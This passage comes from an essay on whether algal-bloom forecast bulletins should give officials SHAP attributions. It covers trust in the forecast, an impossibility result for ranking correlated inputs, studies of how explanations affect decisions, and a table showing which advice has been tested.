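The other worry is that officials will stop trusting a forecast if it comes with a list of unknowns. Tešić and Hahn's experiment provides a little evidence against this, because their note made participants more cautious about causes without significantly changing their view of the factors as predictors. However, the participants were not deciding whether to obey a warning, and the experiment did not measure trust in the system over time.

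Some loss of trust would also be appropriate. An official who believes that the Trieste model catches nearly every toxic case is mistaken, and could delay a routine test because the forecast looked safe. If the error rates are hidden, officials will probably stop trusting the model after the first missed outbreak. Growers also have reason to be wary, because existing forecasts have tended to overestimate how long blooms last, as Stoner and colleagues note. These overestimates are safer for consumers but expensive for businesses waiting to reopen.

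### The case for showing no attributions

An authority could avoid most of these problems by leaving attributions out of its warnings. A decision to close a harvest for a week depends on the risk and the costs, and neither calculation in the invented bay used the SHAP value. A traffic-light warning already shows a level of risk without ranking any inputs.

A mathematical proof also counts against rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, a faithful ranking matches what each model does, a stable one stays the same across equally good models, and a complete one puts every pair of inputs in order. For example, any fixed order of the two identical salinity sensors described earlier misdescribes at least one of the equally good models.

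Changing the value function doesn't solve this. The paper extends the result to conditional SHAP values for inputs that have equal effects and matching positions in the causal graph. In its experiments, switching between two kinds of SHAP value gave no advantage when rankings were unstable.

A bulletin can avoid the theorem's limitation by not ranking every pair of features. It could report "algal counts" and "freshwater conditions" as groups, without ranking the features within each group. This suits officials, who rarely need to know whether salinity ranks above rain.

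The best evidence for withholding a list of reasons from officials comes from Wan and colleagues' study of an employment service. Counsellors who saw SHAP-based reasons judged high-risk cases less accurately than those who did not. Predicting unemployment is a different task from protecting consumers, but this study is the closest thing to a field trial.

By contrast, Marzidovšek and colleagues think authorities need to know the reasons for a model's prediction. Pointing to the model's output alone would be a poor way to justify a closure to angry growers. Attributions can also reveal faults. For example, a chart might show that a warning rested almost entirely on a mistyped salinity reading.

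These are good reasons for somebody to see the attributions, but that could be the expert who reviews the model's output before the warning goes out. The official could receive the measurements instead. "We counted 330 cells of *D. fortii* per litre, and this species makes the toxin" defends a closure better than a bar on a SHAP chart does, and it remains true if the developer retrains the model.

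For routine closures, this division of labour seems the best choice on present evidence. The third paragraph of the September bulletin would then give only the algal counts, without the puzzling remark about the month. Officials who ask for the attributions should still get them, along with the expert's notes, particularly in an unusual season when they need to know whether the forecast depends on proxies. The published charts are already available to anyone.

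### Which advice has been tested

Much of this advice rests on reasoning rather than trials:

| Advice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Add a note that predictors may not be causes | A randomized experiment with lay people judging salaries found that it helped |
| Leave attributions out of routine warnings | Indirect support from six job centres |
| Report correlated inputs as a group | Tests on models support it, but they did not involve readers |
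| Take error rates from a hindcast | Established practice in forecasting; it tests the model, not the wording |
| Revise bulletins with their users | FAO recommends it, and the Namibian workshops practised it, but neither is a controlled comparison |
| Use the ten-item checklist | A proposal; Sarpong and Commey report no trial of whether it prevents misreading |
| State the outside evidence for each top-ranked input | Untested |
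| Use the September bulletin above | Untested |

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations with experts doing their real jobs "remain rare". An authority setting up a warning system could conveniently run one. FAO recommends trying a new system with a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, partly to catch unintended consequences. The authority could ask that group whether they would close the harvest and what they would change to prevent the next bloom. If several proposed holding back the river, the authority could rewrite the bulletin before sending it to anyone else.
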